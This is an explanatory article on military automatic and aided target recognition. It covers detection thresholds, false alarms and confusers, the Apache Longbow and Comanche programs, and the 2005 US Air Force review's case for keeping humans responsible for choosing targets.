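# From automatic to aided target recognition, with a human confirming engagement

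## What automatic and aided target recognition do

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is the use of software to find and name military targets in sensor data. The data may come from a thermal camera, radar, laser scanner or sonar, and the targets have mostly been vehicles, aircraft and ships. *Automatic Target Recognition* (Dougherty, 2005), the report of a study by the US Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board, traces the technology to devices of the early 1960s that could locate one image inside a larger one. For decades armed forces hoped ATR would give them weapons that could find and attack targets unaided, but most of what they have fielded is more modest. In aided target recognition (AiTR), the same kind of software marks possible targets for a human operator, who judges each one before anybody fires.

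Target recognition software appeals to armies because it is fast. Ratches (2011), in *Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology for military target acquisition tasks*, wrote that people were still far better than algorithms at telling targets from background, but too slow to work through everything that sensors collect. A person using the software could acquire targets in about a tenth of the time a person needed alone. His comparison of human and machine skill is fifteen years old and is weak evidence about today's software, but it explains why armies wanted to combine people and software.

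### From a warm smudge to a declaration

Suppose a thermal camera on an armoured vehicle points across a field at the edge of a wood, an hour after sunset. Warmer things look brighter in its picture. A tank is parked under the first trees with its engine still warm and branches across its hull, and at this distance it takes up a few dozen pixels. The picture also contains what engineers call clutter, which here includes two rocks still warm from the day's sun, a patch of warm ground and a bright gap between two trunks.

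The software first filters out noise, corrects dead pixels and steadies the image. Then it searches for candidate regions. *Aided and Automatic Target Recognition* (Ratches, Walters and colleagues, 1997), a review of ten years of US Army research, describes a simple method that slides a pair of nested windows across the picture. The inner window is about the size of a vehicle, and the software keeps any region where its contents stand out enough from the surrounding frame. The right window size depends on the distance, so a laser rangefinder helps a great deal. Without one, the software has to estimate the distance, often by assuming flat ground, and if the estimate is wrong, it searches for an object of the wrong size. At the wood's edge, this step might keep five regions, only one of which is a tank.

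The software next measures each region's features, which are meant to distinguish a tank from a rock. Programs of the early 1980s traced the region's outline, filled it in as a silhouette and computed numbers such as perimeter length or the ratio of height to length. These numbers place the object at a point in a "feature space", and prior training on example images determines which part of that space counts as target. Partial cover, such as branches across a hull, distorts the outline, which was one reason the early programs did badly. From the late 1980s developers turned to templates, stored pictures of each target that the software adjusts for angle and scale and compares with the region. Neural networks instead learn their features from labelled examples.

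All these methods depend on the examples they are built from. A tank's heat pattern changes when it is moving, has just fired or has been rained on, and no collection of images covers every case.

Classification uses the features to sort the candidates into kinds of target and to discard those that resemble none closely enough. The last step is declaration, the decision to attach a label. According to *Definitions and Performance Measures*, a chapter of an engineering textbook on ATR, the usual output is a report that gives the object's position, its category and a probability estimate. "Tank, 0.8" means an 80% chance that the object is a tank only if the training images resemble the scene at hand. The estimate also often assumes that every class of target was equally likely before the image was analyzed.

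A more detailed image allows a more specific label. Detection means finding an object of interest, recognition means naming its class, and identification means naming its type. In Ratches's examples from ground combat, telling a truck from a tank is recognition, and telling an M1 tank from a T72 is identification. He puts an intermediate step before recognition, which is telling tracked vehicles from wheeled ones. In the 1950s John Johnson worked out how much resolution human observers need for each task. According to Ratches and colleagues' summary of his result, a person can detect an object with one line pair, a dark stripe and a bright one, across its smallest dimension. Recognition takes four line pairs and identification eight. Doubling the distance halves the size of an object's image, so a camera that just allows detection at eight kilometres would allow identification at only about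 one.

Correctly identifying a tank as a T-72 does not establish whose it is, because NATO forces have T-72s too.

The software cues the operator by drawing a box around the tank on the screen, perhaps with a word beside it. The operator examines the spot and accepts or rejects the proposal. The operator and the software do not necessarily work from the same images. In one example from the *Definitions and Performance Measures* chapter, the software receives 14-bit images at 120 frames a second, while the operator watches 8-bit video at 30 frames a second. The operator's video has only 256 shades, compared with some 16,000 in the software's images, so the faint difference in heat that triggered the box may not show on the display.

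In a missile's seeker (the sensor and processor in its nose), the same chain can end in a steering command. Ratches and colleagues give the example of a fire-and-forget missile that locks on after launch. In flight, its software recognises candidate targets, selects one, tracks it, picks an aim point and guides the missile in, without anyone needing to see the image.

### Misses and false alarms

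Each candidate region gets a score, and somebody has to set the threshold above which the software declares a target. In an invented test of how that threshold affects performance, the images cover 100 square kilometres and contain 100 real vehicles, and the testers count the results at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Vehicles marked | Vehicles missed | False alarms | Share of marks that are real |
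|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 55 | 45 | 4 | 93% |
| Middle | 80 | 20 | 30 | 73% |
| Low | 95 | 5 | 200 | 32% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots such results, with the share of targets detected on the vertical axis and false alarms on the horizontal axis. For airborne sensors the horizontal axis usually gives false alarms per square kilometre, so the three points here lie at 0.04, 0.3 and 2. Choosing a threshold selects a point on the curve, called the operating point. Going from the middle setting to the low one finds 15 more vehicles but adds 170 false alarms. Changing the threshold only moves the operating point along the curve, and engineers need a better sensor, a better algorithm or an easier scene to improve the curve itself.

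Dougherty calls any claim that gives a detection rate without a false alarm rate meaningless. Software that marked every pixel as a target would find every target, but it would also raise false alarms everywhere else. The test conditions matter just as much. His report gives the example of picking out boys from a mixed group by height alone. A threshold of six foot one finds 20% of the boys and wrongly picks 1% of the girls. If the boys came from the basketball team and the girls from the gymnastics team, the same threshold would do much better, but only because the two groups differ more in height.

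The curve also doesn't show how rare targets are. If those 100 square kilometres held five vehicles instead of 100, the middle setting would find about four of them and still produce about 30 false alarms. Fewer than one in eight of the marks an operator checked would be a real target, and the rest would be false alarms such as rocks.

The tolerable operating point therefore depends on what happens after the system declares a target. If an operator checks each mark, a false alarm takes up attention and time, though Ratches warned that ground crews would switch the system off if it produced too many. Without that check, the weapon attacks the falsely marked object, such as a rock or a farmer's truck. If the system misses a tank, an operator who is still searching may find it anyway.

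Engineers use a separate table, called a confusion matrix, to show how often the software correctly names what it finds. The rows show what the objects really were, and the columns show what the software called them. The matrix below covers the 110 marks from the middle threshold, again with invented numbers.

| Actual object | Called tank | Called truck | Called personnel carrier |
|---|---|---|---|
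| 40 tanks | 32 | 2 | 6 |
| 30 military trucks | 1 | 24 | 5 |
| 10 armoured personnel carriers | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 30 false alarms | 9 | 18 | 3 |

The software correctly identifies 61 of the 80 real targets, or 76%, including 80% of the tanks. But it labels 46 objects as tanks when only 32 of them are, so three in ten of those labels are wrong. The bottom row of the matrix shows the confusers, which are civilian trucks and other non-targets that resemble targets. Without that row, the "tank" label would look 86% reliable, because the matrix would describe a test in which every object was a target.

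Ratches and colleagues published a matrix from US Army tests of the software of their day. Human observers who had to choose among eight vehicles correctly identified an M60 tank 77% of the time, compared with 17% for the software. The software detected about the same share of targets as the humans but raised about 35 times as many false alarms. The humans also mixed up different vehicles than the software did. This is encouraging for systems in which a human checks the software's output, because a checker who made the same mistakes as the software would catch none of them.

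### Who decides

Discussions of target recognition often conflate three things: software that cues, software that ranks or aims, and a weapon that fires without confirmation. Cueing puts a mark on a display, and nothing further happens until the operator acts. Ranking sorts the marks, for instance by how dangerous the targets seem. The operator still chooses, but the ranking influences the choice, because someone with time to judge only three of ten marks will judge the top three. Aiming, such as finding the point on the hull where a missile should strike, can happen after a person has chosen the target. When a weapon fires without confirmation, no person accepts or rejects the particular object it hits.

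Dougherty found that ATR was not ready for autonomous weapon release in 2005, but that terminal guidance, the steering of a weapon onto its target in the last part of the flight, was well within the technology's reach. The two tasks can use similar software, but in terminal guidance a person has already designated the target. The remaining search area is so small that false alarms are unlikely, so engineers can set the detection threshold low to avoid failing to detect the target. Dougherty treated designating an object as a target as strictly a human decision.

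Human factors research offers a finer scale. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divide the functions a machine can take over into four: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, from not at all to fully. The scale applies to target recognition as follows.

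| System | Acquiring information | Analysing it | Choosing an action | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sight that cues | Camera scans | Software marks and names | Operator | Operator fires |
| Display that ranks | Camera scans | Software marks and names | Software proposes an order, operator chooses | Operator fires |
| Missile steered onto a chosen target | Seeker's sensor | Software finds the chosen target again | Operator, before launch | Seeker steers |
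| Missile that picks its target after launch | Seeker's sensor | Software marks and names | Software | Seeker steers |

Confirming an engagement is part of choosing an action. The scale shows who is formally responsible for that choice, but an operator with the power to choose may do little more than agree with the machine. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, accept the criticism that models of this type may not describe how operators behave in complex systems.

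Calling a system "ATR" does not show whether a human checks its output. The Automatic Target Recognition Working Group (ATRWG), a consortium of US government and industry, set out to standardise image formats and the criteria for judging performance. Its 1980s definition of ATR, which Dougherty reprints, covers recognition both without human intervention and with a human in the loop. The *Definitions and Performance Measures* chapter records a narrow use of the term, for unaided processing, and a use wider than ATRWG's, for the whole field of military image exploitation. The Doolittle Institute's *Research Area 3*, a call for research on weapon seekers, uses "ATR" for both "Automatic Target Recognition" and "Autonomous Target Reacquisition". A budget line for "ATR" may therefore fund software that draws a box on a screen or a missile that picks its own target. In the strict sense, ATR means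 that no human checks the result before a person or machine acts on it, while aided target recognition (AiTR) includes that check.

The value of the human check depends partly on the state of the person who makes it. Workload is the demand that tasks place on an operator's attention and time. Researchers measure it by asking operators to rate it, or by giving them a second task and recording their performance on it.

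Engineers disagree on whether cues reduce workload. The *Definitions and Performance Measures* chapter describes the function of AiTR as reducing workload. Dougherty expected cues to make image analysts more productive without reducing their workload. Both could be right about different jobs. A gunner with one field to watch may gain some rest, while an analyst who always has more images waiting uses the time saved to review them.

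Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion, or to overlook what the system did not flag, instead of checking for oneself. An operator viewing a thermal image of a treeline might accept that a warm rock is a tank because the software drew a box around it, or might never search a stretch of trees where the software drew no box.

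## Target recognition in the Apache Longbow and Comanche helicopters

In the 1980s the US Army expected its attack helicopters to fight columns of Warsaw Pact tanks. A helicopter could destroy tanks from several kilometres away, but if it hovered in view of the column's air defences it would soon be shot down. Crews planned to hide behind trees or a ridge, rise for a few seconds to look, and drop back. The Army wanted Comanche, a scout and attack helicopter it began developing in 1983, to get behind cover within two seconds, and it wanted the crew to find targets faster than the enemy could engage the helicopter.

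A person searching by eye cannot work that fast. A sight zoomed in far enough to show a tank at several kilometres covers only a narrow slice of the landscape. If the slice is three degrees wide, a 90-degree sector contains 30 of them, and a gunner who spends two seconds on each needs a minute to search the sector.

One response was to do without the operator, and from the late 1970s the US services worked on munitions that would find tanks by themselves once sent to the right area. The Air Force's Wasp was a small missile with a radar seeker, which aircraft would release in swarms. The Army's SADARM (Sense and Destroy Armor) came down by parachute from an artillery shell, scanned the ground and fired a metal slug at a vehicle it detected. The Army's BAT (Brilliant Anti-Tank) submunition was to glide towards the noise of a tank column and home in on the heat of one vehicle. LOCAAS (Low Cost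 Autonomous Attack System), an Air Force project of the 1990s, was a small winged munition that would search with a laser scanner and attack whatever matched its stored vehicle shapes. With all four, the last human decision was where to send the weapon, and nobody would look at the particular vehicle before the weapon hit it.

The helicopter programs kept the crew and tried to speed up its search.

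### From radar scan to missile launch

The Apache Longbow is a version of the Army's AH-64 attack helicopter with a fire control radar, which finds targets and passes their positions to the weapons. Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman build the radar together, and the first unit received it in 1998, according to Lockheed Martin's *LONGBOW FCR*.

The Longbow radar's antenna sits in a dome above the rotor, so the pilot can keep the rest of the aircraft behind the trees while the radar scans over them. It uses millimetre waves, which pass through smoke and bad weather that block a camera's view. According to Northrop Grumman's *AN/APG-78 Longbow Fire Control Radar*, the original version detected targets out to 8 kilometres, and the version for the newest Apaches reaches 16. Doubling the range quadruples the area the radar covers and the number of objects the crew may have to judge.

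The processor then searches the echoes for vehicles. A moving vehicle shifts the frequency of its echo, which separates it from the ground around it. A parked vehicle does not, so the processor has to distinguish it from rocks and buildings by the strength and structure of its echo.

The radar then classifies what it has detected into broad groups such as tracked vehicles, wheeled vehicles, air defence units, helicopters and aeroplanes. Telling tracked vehicles from wheeled ones still falls short of recognition, because the tracked group includes enemy tanks, troop carriers, friendly tanks and possibly bulldozers.

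For some targets the crew gets a more specific label from a second device in the same mount, the radar frequency interferometer, a passive receiver that picks up enemy radar signals and compares them with a stored library. According to the U.S. Army's *AH-64 Apache*, a late-1990s plan for bringing the helicopter into service, if the fire control radar has detected an object in the same direction as a known emitter, the system identifies the object from its signals. It can also trigger a "mini-search" by the fire control radar in the direction of a new signal. This helps against air defence vehicles, which have to transmit to operate, but not against ordinary tanks, which carry no radar.

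The system then ranks the targets. According to Northrop Grumman, it can handle 256 at once and selects the 16 of highest priority for the crew to evaluate and, "if desired", attack. Under the Army's plan, a separate map-like display shows all the detected targets, so the crew can look beyond those 16, but a crew with only seconds to spare will presumably start at the top of the list. Because the radar doesn't classify targets by nationality, a friendly tank can rank as high as an enemy one.

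A crew member selects a target and fires a Hellfire missile that has its own radar seeker. Under the Army's plan, the seeker locks on before launch if the target is moving, or if it is stationary and close. If the target is stationary and far away, the missile finds it shortly after launch. In both cases the crew can fire and then move back behind cover, whereas the laser-guided Hellfire needs someone to keep a laser on the target until impact.

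Locking on after launch leaves more to the software. The seeker has to search near the position it received for the object the crew selected, and no one can check that it found the right one. Still, the crew chose the object and the missile searches only around that object's position, so this is much closer to terminal guidance than to BAT listening for a column.

At the time of *Comanche Helicopter* (1992), a review by Congress's General Accounting Office, the Army planned to fit the radar to only 227 of its Apaches, a little over a quarter. An Apache without the radar could accept a target from one that had it and fire the radar-guided missile with very little exposure. Its crew still formally decided to fire, but might have only the other aircraft's radar report to base that decision on, because none of its own sensors had detected the target.

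### What the crew could check

Radar-equipped Apaches also carry the Target Acquisition and Designation Sight (TADS), a set of television and thermal cameras in the nose. The U.S. Army intended the radar to search for targets and TADS to identify them. The crew could centre the sight on the highest-priority target, and the gunner could switch between the two displays at a touch. He could also overlay the radar's symbols on the camera picture to see how they related to the terrain. If he suspected a particular treeline, he could point TADS at it and have the radar make a quick, narrow search there.

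| What the crew needs to know | From the radar and its receiver | From TADS |
|---|---|---|
| Where the object is | Yes, even through smoke and rain | Yes, in a clear line of sight |
| Whether it has tracks or wheels | Usually, with some errors | Yes, if it is close enough |
| What type of vehicle it is | Only if it transmits a known radar signal | At shorter range |
| Whose vehicle it is | Not from its class | Sometimes, at short range |

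The crew could not always use TADS to check what the radar had found. The Army bought the radar partly for use in fog, rain and battlefield smoke, where cameras work worst. In those conditions, the crew had to rely on the radar's identification or hold fire. TADS is in the nose and the radar is above the rotor, so a pilot who can stay mostly behind cover while using the radar has to expose more of the aircraft to use the cameras. Crews could also detect and hit vehicles well beyond the range at which a thermal image showed whose they were.

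The cockpit displays helped somewhat with the last row of the table. They combined detected targets with the battle plan graphics, so a crew could reason that a tracked vehicle on the far side of a boundary line was probably hostile. That reasoning depends on everyone being in their planned positions and on the crew knowing exactly where it is looking.

On 17 February 1991, a week before the ground offensive of the Gulf War, Apaches from an American battalion fired on American vehicles and killed two soldiers. An Army training film presented by CENTCOM (2025), the US military command for the Middle East, lists rules of engagement, failures to tell friend from foe and battlefield confusion among the causes. GAO's investigation report, *Apache Helicopter Fratricide Incident*, found no evidence that equipment failure was to blame. The battalion commander's cannon had failed, and some observers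 speculated that cannon fire would have done less damage than missiles and given the vehicles' crews a chance to identify themselves. The investigators responded that the two Apaches flying with him had working cannon and could have fired warning shots.

Those Apaches had no Longbow radar. The training film uses their gun camera footage, so the crews evidently had an image of the vehicles and still took them for the enemy. A radar label would not have prevented the mistake, because "tracked vehicle" also correctly describes American armour. The incident is evidence against firing on radar classification alone, and against assuming that a crew looking through the sight will identify the target correctly.

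Armed forces usually keep their rules of engagement secret, so it is hard to establish how far the fear of such incidents restricted radar-only shots. The Army, in its plan, and Northrop Grumman both refer to "positive" identification only in connection with the optical sight, which suggests that neither considered the radar's classification of a target sufficient. Lockheed Martin calls the radar "battle-proven" in Afghanistan and Iraq but does not say how many missiles were fired on radar data alone.

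The fighting in Iraq after 2003 made the problem worse. StrategyPage's *Warplanes* (2010), an article on a military news site and not a strong source, reports that urban combat there boosted Arrowhead, a new set of night vision and targeting equipment for the Apache. Crews wanted to hover at about 800 metres, out of reach of most small arms, and watch who was doing what in the streets below. This was nearly the reverse of the tactic the Army had wanted the Longbow radar for. A crew watching a street from that height has more than a few seconds, and the people it is looking for may differ from everyone else only in what they are carrying or doing. A radar that sorts vehicles by class is of little use for this. Where the rules required positive identification and civilians or friendly troops were close by, a radar return would hardly have been enough.

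### Comanche's aided detection software

Comanche's designers originally hoped that automation would do the work of a second crew member. The Army planned a single-seat version in which one pilot would fly, find targets and fire. Preliminary research in 1987 showed that this was too much for one person, and the Army added a copilot-gunner. GAO reported that studies had found available technology would not reduce the workload to an acceptable level. The second seat added weight and cost to a helicopter the Army had presented to Congress as inexpensive.

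With two people aboard, the software's role changed to assisting the crew. The Army called it Aided Target Detection/Classification, and it worked on images from the helicopter's thermal sight. The crew would choose a sector, and the sight would sweep it automatically and start tracking high-priority targets. The software had to sort targets into roughly the same classes as the Longbow radar did, but recognition was desirable rather than required. The Army also planned to fit that radar to about a third of its Comanches.

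Several of the Army's requirements gave the crew control over the displayed targets. The crew set the priority order, and the software had to re-rank the list after a crew member intervened. The crew also needed a quick way to clear false targets from the display, so the Army evidently expected some. For later versions, it wanted no more than one false target in each scanned sector, a strict standard for a thermal camera scanning terrain with many warm rocks and sunlit walls.

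The Army also required the sight to store its images and display them at once, with highlights over the places most likely to hold a threat. The crew could then rise above the trees, let the sight sweep the sector, and drop back behind cover to study the images. This would have eased the time pressure on the crew's judgment, because they would have been exposed only during the sweep.

Parked vehicles were harder to find than moving ones, both in thermal images and on radar. For crews searching without the software, the Army set separate range requirements for a warm tank driving across the field of view and for a parked tank that had cooled to almost the temperature of its surroundings. Software that starts by looking for regions of high contrast also has difficulty finding the cooled tank, because it stands out little from its surroundings and there is no motion to detect.

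As early as 1992, GAO listed the software among the program's technical risks and warned that it "could produce excessive false alarm rates". GAO rated the risk medium, which generally meant that engineers had demonstrated some capability, but not the level expected of the fully integrated technology.

The Pentagon's test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), was blunter about the helicopter as a whole in *Comanche (RAH-66)*, its fiscal year 1999 entry on the program. DOT&E called the aircraft less mature than one might expect at that point and criticized the seven criteria it had to meet before full development as narrow. One criterion was the range at which the thermal sensor allowed recognition at night and another concerned the fire control radar, but none mentioned the aided detection software by name. No operational testing, in which ordinary crews use the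 equipment under realistic conditions, had taken place or would take place before 2004.

Two years later, GAO's *Defense Acquisition* (2001) reported that the program office rated as high risk the integration of the mission equipment, which included the target acquisition system. The contractor was short of software engineers and expected to have about 1.4 million of 1.9 million lines of code ready when equipment testing began on the first pre-production aircraft. The Army had tested the thermal sensor on a Black Hawk transport helicopter but not on Comanche, where it had to work with the rest of the electronics. The Army planned to finish demonstrating the complete package in December 2006, the month it would decide on full-rate production.

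The test office's entry for fiscal year 2003, also titled *Comanche (RAH-66)*, reports that in laboratory tests the recognition software's performance was "outstanding" in known terrain but could degrade in places with complex thermal and spatial clutter. The entry still lists the software among the program's open technical challenges.

This is what one would expect of programs that depend on their example images, but it is weak evidence. The test office gave no detection or false alarm rates, so "outstanding" could describe almost any operating point. The comparison also confuses familiarity with difficulty, because it sets terrain the developers knew against complex clutter. The summary therefore doesn't show whether the software would have coped with simple but unfamiliar terrain, which was important because the Army might send the helicopter anywhere in the world.

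The Army cancelled Comanche in February 2004. Tests that might have answered the question were not due to begin until fiscal year 2005, so the software never underwent an operational test.

Target recognition probably had little to do with Comanche's cancellation. By 2001 the program's estimated cost had risen to $48.1 billion, almost $4.8 billion more than in GAO's 1999 review. Over the same period the helicopter had gained 653 pounds, and it could not climb at the required rate without more engine power. DOT&E thought it highly unlikely that the Army could deliver the expected performance within the budget and schedule. The Congressional Research Service's *Army Aviation* (2003) reports that the Pentagon cut the planned purchase in half in late 2002. The enemy that Comanche was meant to fight had disappeared more than ten years earlier. The detection software contributed to the delays in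 the mission equipment, but the reviewers treated it as one of many problems, along with the antennas, the radar signature and a gun that was hard to keep steady, and none of them suggested that better target recognition would have saved the program.

### Whether the Army retreated from automation

A 2019 account by Don Reago, the director of the Army's night vision and electronic sensors organisation, suggests that the Army wanted an aid to the crew all along, and did not settle for one after failing to automate target recognition. Reago told Breaking Defense's *ATLAS*, an article about a new gunnery system for armoured vehicles, that he had worked for 30 years on what the Army called *assisted* target recognition. He said the Army had always avoided the more common term "automated" because it played down the role of humans. He also said that in those 30 years no senior Army leader had told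 him that the human should be taken out.

Reago had a reason to stress the point, since the Army was then responding to headlines about robotic "killing machines", but the two helicopter programs largely support him. The Army's name for Comanche's software began with "aided", and its requirements gave the crew ways to reorder and reject what the software proposed. The Longbow radar searched for targets and ranked them automatically but left the launch to the crew. Neither program set out to have the helicopter fire by itself, so the Army had no such plan to abandon. It did give up the single-seat Comanche, but even in that design the pilot would have confirmed each target.

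"Always" is too strong for the Army as a whole. The 1997 review of the Army's research by Ratches and colleagues has both "aided" and "automatic" in its title, and one of its examples is a missile that selects its own target after launch. BAT and SADARM were also Army weapons. Reago's account fits the sensors his organisation developed for soldiers and crews to look through, but not the munitions that other parts of the Army were developing in the same decades.

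The word "retreat" is more accurate for some of those munitions. The Army later turned BAT into Viper Strike, a glide weapon that homes in on a laser spot that someone holds on a chosen target. The Air Force never fielded Wasp or LOCAAS, and its own reviewers concluded in 2005 that ATR was not ready to release weapons autonomously. But the Army fired SADARM in Iraq in 2003 with no one confirming the individual vehicles it struck.

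## The 2005 US Air Force review of target recognition

In the spring of 2004 the Secretary of the Air Force and the service's chief of staff asked the Scientific Advisory Board for a quick study of ATR. They wanted to know how well the algorithms worked in different environments, what limited them, and how far the Air Force could move from assisted to fully automated target recognition.

Dougherty, of the missile and radar manufacturer Raytheon, chaired the study. Between January and March 2005, his panel spent nine days hearing from military laboratories, intelligence organisations and defence companies. The panel concluded that no foreseeable advance would dramatically improve ATR in the near term, and that the software could aid the judgment of pilots and image analysts but not replace it.

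Raytheon, SAIC and MITRE all briefed the panel and had staff on it, so the panel's advice to keep investing in ATR deserves somewhat less weight. Its finding that the software was not ready to release weapons by itself is more credible, because it ran against those organisations' interests.

The few systems already in service also gave little reason to expect a sudden advance. Cruise missiles matched the terrain below with stored data to correct their navigation, and the Apache Longbow's radar sorted vehicles into classes. Each did a narrow job and needed repeated rounds of development, which for the Longbow took more than ten years before production.

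### What the radar tests found

Most of the panel's evidence concerned synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which combines the echoes an aircraft collects along its flight path into a detailed image of the ground. SAR works at night and through cloud. Independent evaluators had tested several developers' algorithms on images withheld from the developers, so the results are more trustworthy than a manufacturer's own figures.

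The radar could resolve details about 0.3 metres across. The test images showed 12 military targets and 15 other vehicles used as confusers, seen from 10, 15 and 25 degrees above the horizontal. The evaluators varied the backgrounds and partly hid some vehicles. They also included several examples and variants of the same type of vehicle, and changed the positions of doors, turrets and hatches. Dougherty gives the results at two operating points on the ROC curve.

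| Measure | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Targets detected | 90% | 50% |
| False alarms from clutter, per square kilometre | about 1 | about 0.02 |
| Detected targets identified correctly | 85% | 95% |
| Non-targets declared to be targets | 50% | 10% |

The sensitive setting found nearly twice as many targets as the strict one but produced 50 times as many false alarms from clutter. Identification was better at the strict setting partly because the software only had to identify the easier targets. The software found and correctly identified about three quarters of all targets present at the sensitive setting and just under half at the strict one.

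The most troubling result, in the last row, was that the software at its sensitive setting declared half of the non-targets to be targets. It did the same for 90% of non-target vehicles about the same size as a target. It also labeled each of these vehicles as a military type from its training, so an operator could have seen a civilian truck on the screen labeled as a missile launcher.

Fifteen confusers are a small sample, so a different fifteen might have produced a much better or worse figure. But according to Dougherty, most developers and testers did not examine the problem at all.

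### The case against autonomous weapons

Dougherty tied his warning about autonomous use specifically to the confuser result. If software mistakes one type of enemy tank for another, the weapon still hits an enemy tank. A false alarm from clutter may waste a missile on a clump of trees. But a confuser may be a civilian truck or an allied vehicle with people inside.

A stricter threshold also helped much less with confusers than with clutter. Moving from the sensitive to the strict setting cut false alarms from clutter by a factor of 50, but cut the share of confusers declared targets by only a factor of five. This is unsurprising, since a truck looks much more like a military vehicle than a tree does.

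Suppose ten enemy vehicles are on a road with 100 other vehicles, and a weapon attacks everything that the software declares to be a target. With the error rates from the tests, the weapon would attack nine enemy vehicles and 50 others at the sensitive setting. At the strict setting, it would attack five of the ten enemy vehicles and ten others, so two out of three attacks would still hit the wrong vehicle.

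Dougherty thought the surest remedy was to train the software on examples of non-target vehicles. That would help with the vehicles in the training set, but civilian vehicles vary without obvious limit, and the Air Force could not know in advance which ones it would meet in the next war.

A supporter of autonomous weapons could propose using them only where every vehicle belongs to the enemy. The tests don't rule this out, and Dougherty himself wrote that the danger was greatest in areas with civilian or friendly activity. But the commander would then have to establish who is in the area and be sure that nobody else will enter it, so a person would still be making the distinction that the software failed to make.

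The panel also wrote that false alarm rates were too high for weapons, that correct identification was not frequent enough, and that a weapon had little room or electrical power for a computer. It said these shortcomings together led to constraints under the rules of engagement and the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the US armed forces.

On this reasoning, the legal constraints result largely from the software's errors, and the panel expected further research to ease them over time. It warned against using them as an excuse to stop exploring the technology. But it also reserved the choice of targets for humans, and did not say whether sufficiently accurate software would change that.

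The panel had no such reservations about terminal guidance, where software could correct for errors in navigation or in the target's reported position, or choose the point on the target to hit.

At the radar tests' rate of one false alarm per square kilometre, software that searches 100 square kilometres will produce about 100 false alarms. If it searches only within 100 metres of a target's reported position, it covers about 0.03 square kilometres and will usually produce none. The smaller area reduces the confuser problem but doesn't remove it, because a similar vehicle parked beside the target could still mislead the software.

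### What false alarms cost a search

Having a person check each detection avoids many of these mistakes, but it takes time. Dougherty analysed two-step searches, in which a sensor first covers a wide area and marks possible targets, and then the same sensor or another one examines each mark more closely. Pairing a coarse sensor with a sharper one this way takes little radio bandwidth, because the first has to send little more than a location.

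In the simplest case, a single sensor has to stop searching whenever it checks a mark. Suppose it searches A square kilometres an hour, produces F false alarms per square kilometre, and needs T hours for each check. One hour of searching produces A × F false alarms, which take A × F × T hours to check. The sensor therefore needs 1 + AFT hours in total to deal with A square kilometres, and its effective search rate is

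A / (1 + AFT)

Dougherty's worked examples use a search rate of 4,000 square kilometres an hour and checks of one to five minutes. He did not combine these values with the results of the radar tests, so the following calculation is an illustration, not a finding of the panel. It assumes each check takes one minute.

| Measure | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms in each hour of searching | 4,000 | 80 |
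| Time needed to check them | 67 hours | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| Effective search rate, in square kilometres an hour | 59 | 1,714 |
| Share of targets detected | 90% | 50% |
| Search rate multiplied by share detected | 53 | 857 |

The last row compares the two settings by how quickly they find targets, which depends on both how much ground the sensor covers and what share of the targets there it detects. The strict setting finds them about 16 times as fast. If there were one target in every 1,000 square kilometres, the sensor would find one about every 70 minutes at the strict setting and one about every 19 hours at the sensitive setting.

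The advantage depends on how long checks take. With these figures, the sensitive setting would find more targets only if each check took less than about three quarters of a second. The advantage also depends on having plenty of ground left to search. If the target must be within 50 square kilometres and the crew has an hour, the sensitive setting is better, because the sensor can cover the whole area in that time and detect 90% of the targets.

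The calculation overstates the strict setting's performance because it counts only false alarms from clutter. If every square kilometre also contained two confuser vehicles, the software at the strict setting would declare 10% of them to be targets. That would raise the false alarm rate from 0.02 to 0.22 and cut the effective search rate from 1,714 to about 255 square kilometres an hour. The strict setting would still find more targets than the sensitive one, but false alarms from confuser vehicles would take up most of the time it saved.

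A second aircraft could check the marks while the first kept searching. If it had to fly over each one, it would need a speed of about A√F to keep up. With the same inputs, that is 4,000 kilometres an hour at the sensitive setting, more than three times the speed of sound, and about 566 kilometres an hour at the strict setting. Two aircraft flying at 300 kilometres an hour could share the checking at the strict setting.

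All these calculations measure how much time confirmation takes, not how accurate it is, because they assume that the checker recognises every real target and never accepts a false one. The search rate is also generous, since a radar usually covers ground more slowly when it collects images as detailed as those in the tests.

### Image analysts and pilots

The Air Force had this problem with Global Hawk, a high-altitude surveillance drone. Commanders limited its collection to what analysts could examine, a small fraction of what its sensors could gather. They preferred ordinary cameras on clear days and infrared cameras on clear nights. They used the radar only when neither would work, and only for detailed images of small areas.

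According to Dougherty, software working on single radar images with one-metre resolution produced up to 100 times too many false alarms for screening the images that one Global Hawk could collect at its maximum rate. An analyst could not have checked all the detections in the time available.

The panel thought assisted recognition would help analysts get through more of the high-priority images, while fully automated recognition would process lower-priority images so that the drone could collect at full capacity. This was as close as the panel came to endorsing full automation, and it concerned intelligence images, where an error does not cause a weapon to be fired. Little is lost if the software misses a vehicle in an image that no analyst would have had time to open.

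Global Hawk's unused capacity also helps explain why the panel expected cueing to raise analysts' output but not reduce their workload. As analysts worked faster, commanders could let the drone collect more.

Many analysts resisted the software, and Dougherty blamed this partly on its crude displays, which often replaced one kind of confusion with another. The panel expected a quick benefit from simpler tools, such as software that ranks images by priority. It also favoured change detection, which compares new and earlier images of a place to show what has arrived or left. Change detection needs no detailed library of target types, but someone has to arrange for the aircraft to photograph the same place more than once.

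Pilots had little time, small displays, less capable sensors than a surveillance aircraft, and several other tasks to do under stress. They were also legally responsible for following the rules of engagement, and a mistake could have severe consequences. An analyst who doubts a mark can often compare it with other images, but a pilot may have to decide within seconds and with a poor data connection.

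The panel therefore recommended ATR to pilots only for constrained problems. It could help them find ground targets within a small search area, for the same reason it worked in terminal guidance. It could also identify other aircraft with high confidence, an easier task because the sky is much less cluttered than the ground.

An accurate aid could deteriorate if nobody maintained it. In one program, engineers changed the sensor between development and production, so the expensive library of target images they had collected with the old sensor worked less well with the new one. Dougherty wanted steady funding for such libraries and an independent centre to test both assisted and automated systems before the Air Force bought them.

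### The Army's difficulties in 2011

Ratches reached a similar conclusion six years later from a different kind of evidence. The Air Force panel had mostly considered radar images taken from above, but he was mainly interested in soldiers and vehicle crews searching for targets at ground level with thermal cameras. Searching from the ground is harder. An aircraft's height can be used to estimate its distance to an object, while a camera on the ground has everything from nearby bushes to the horizon in view. Vehicles are also easier to tell apart from their surroundings when seen from above.

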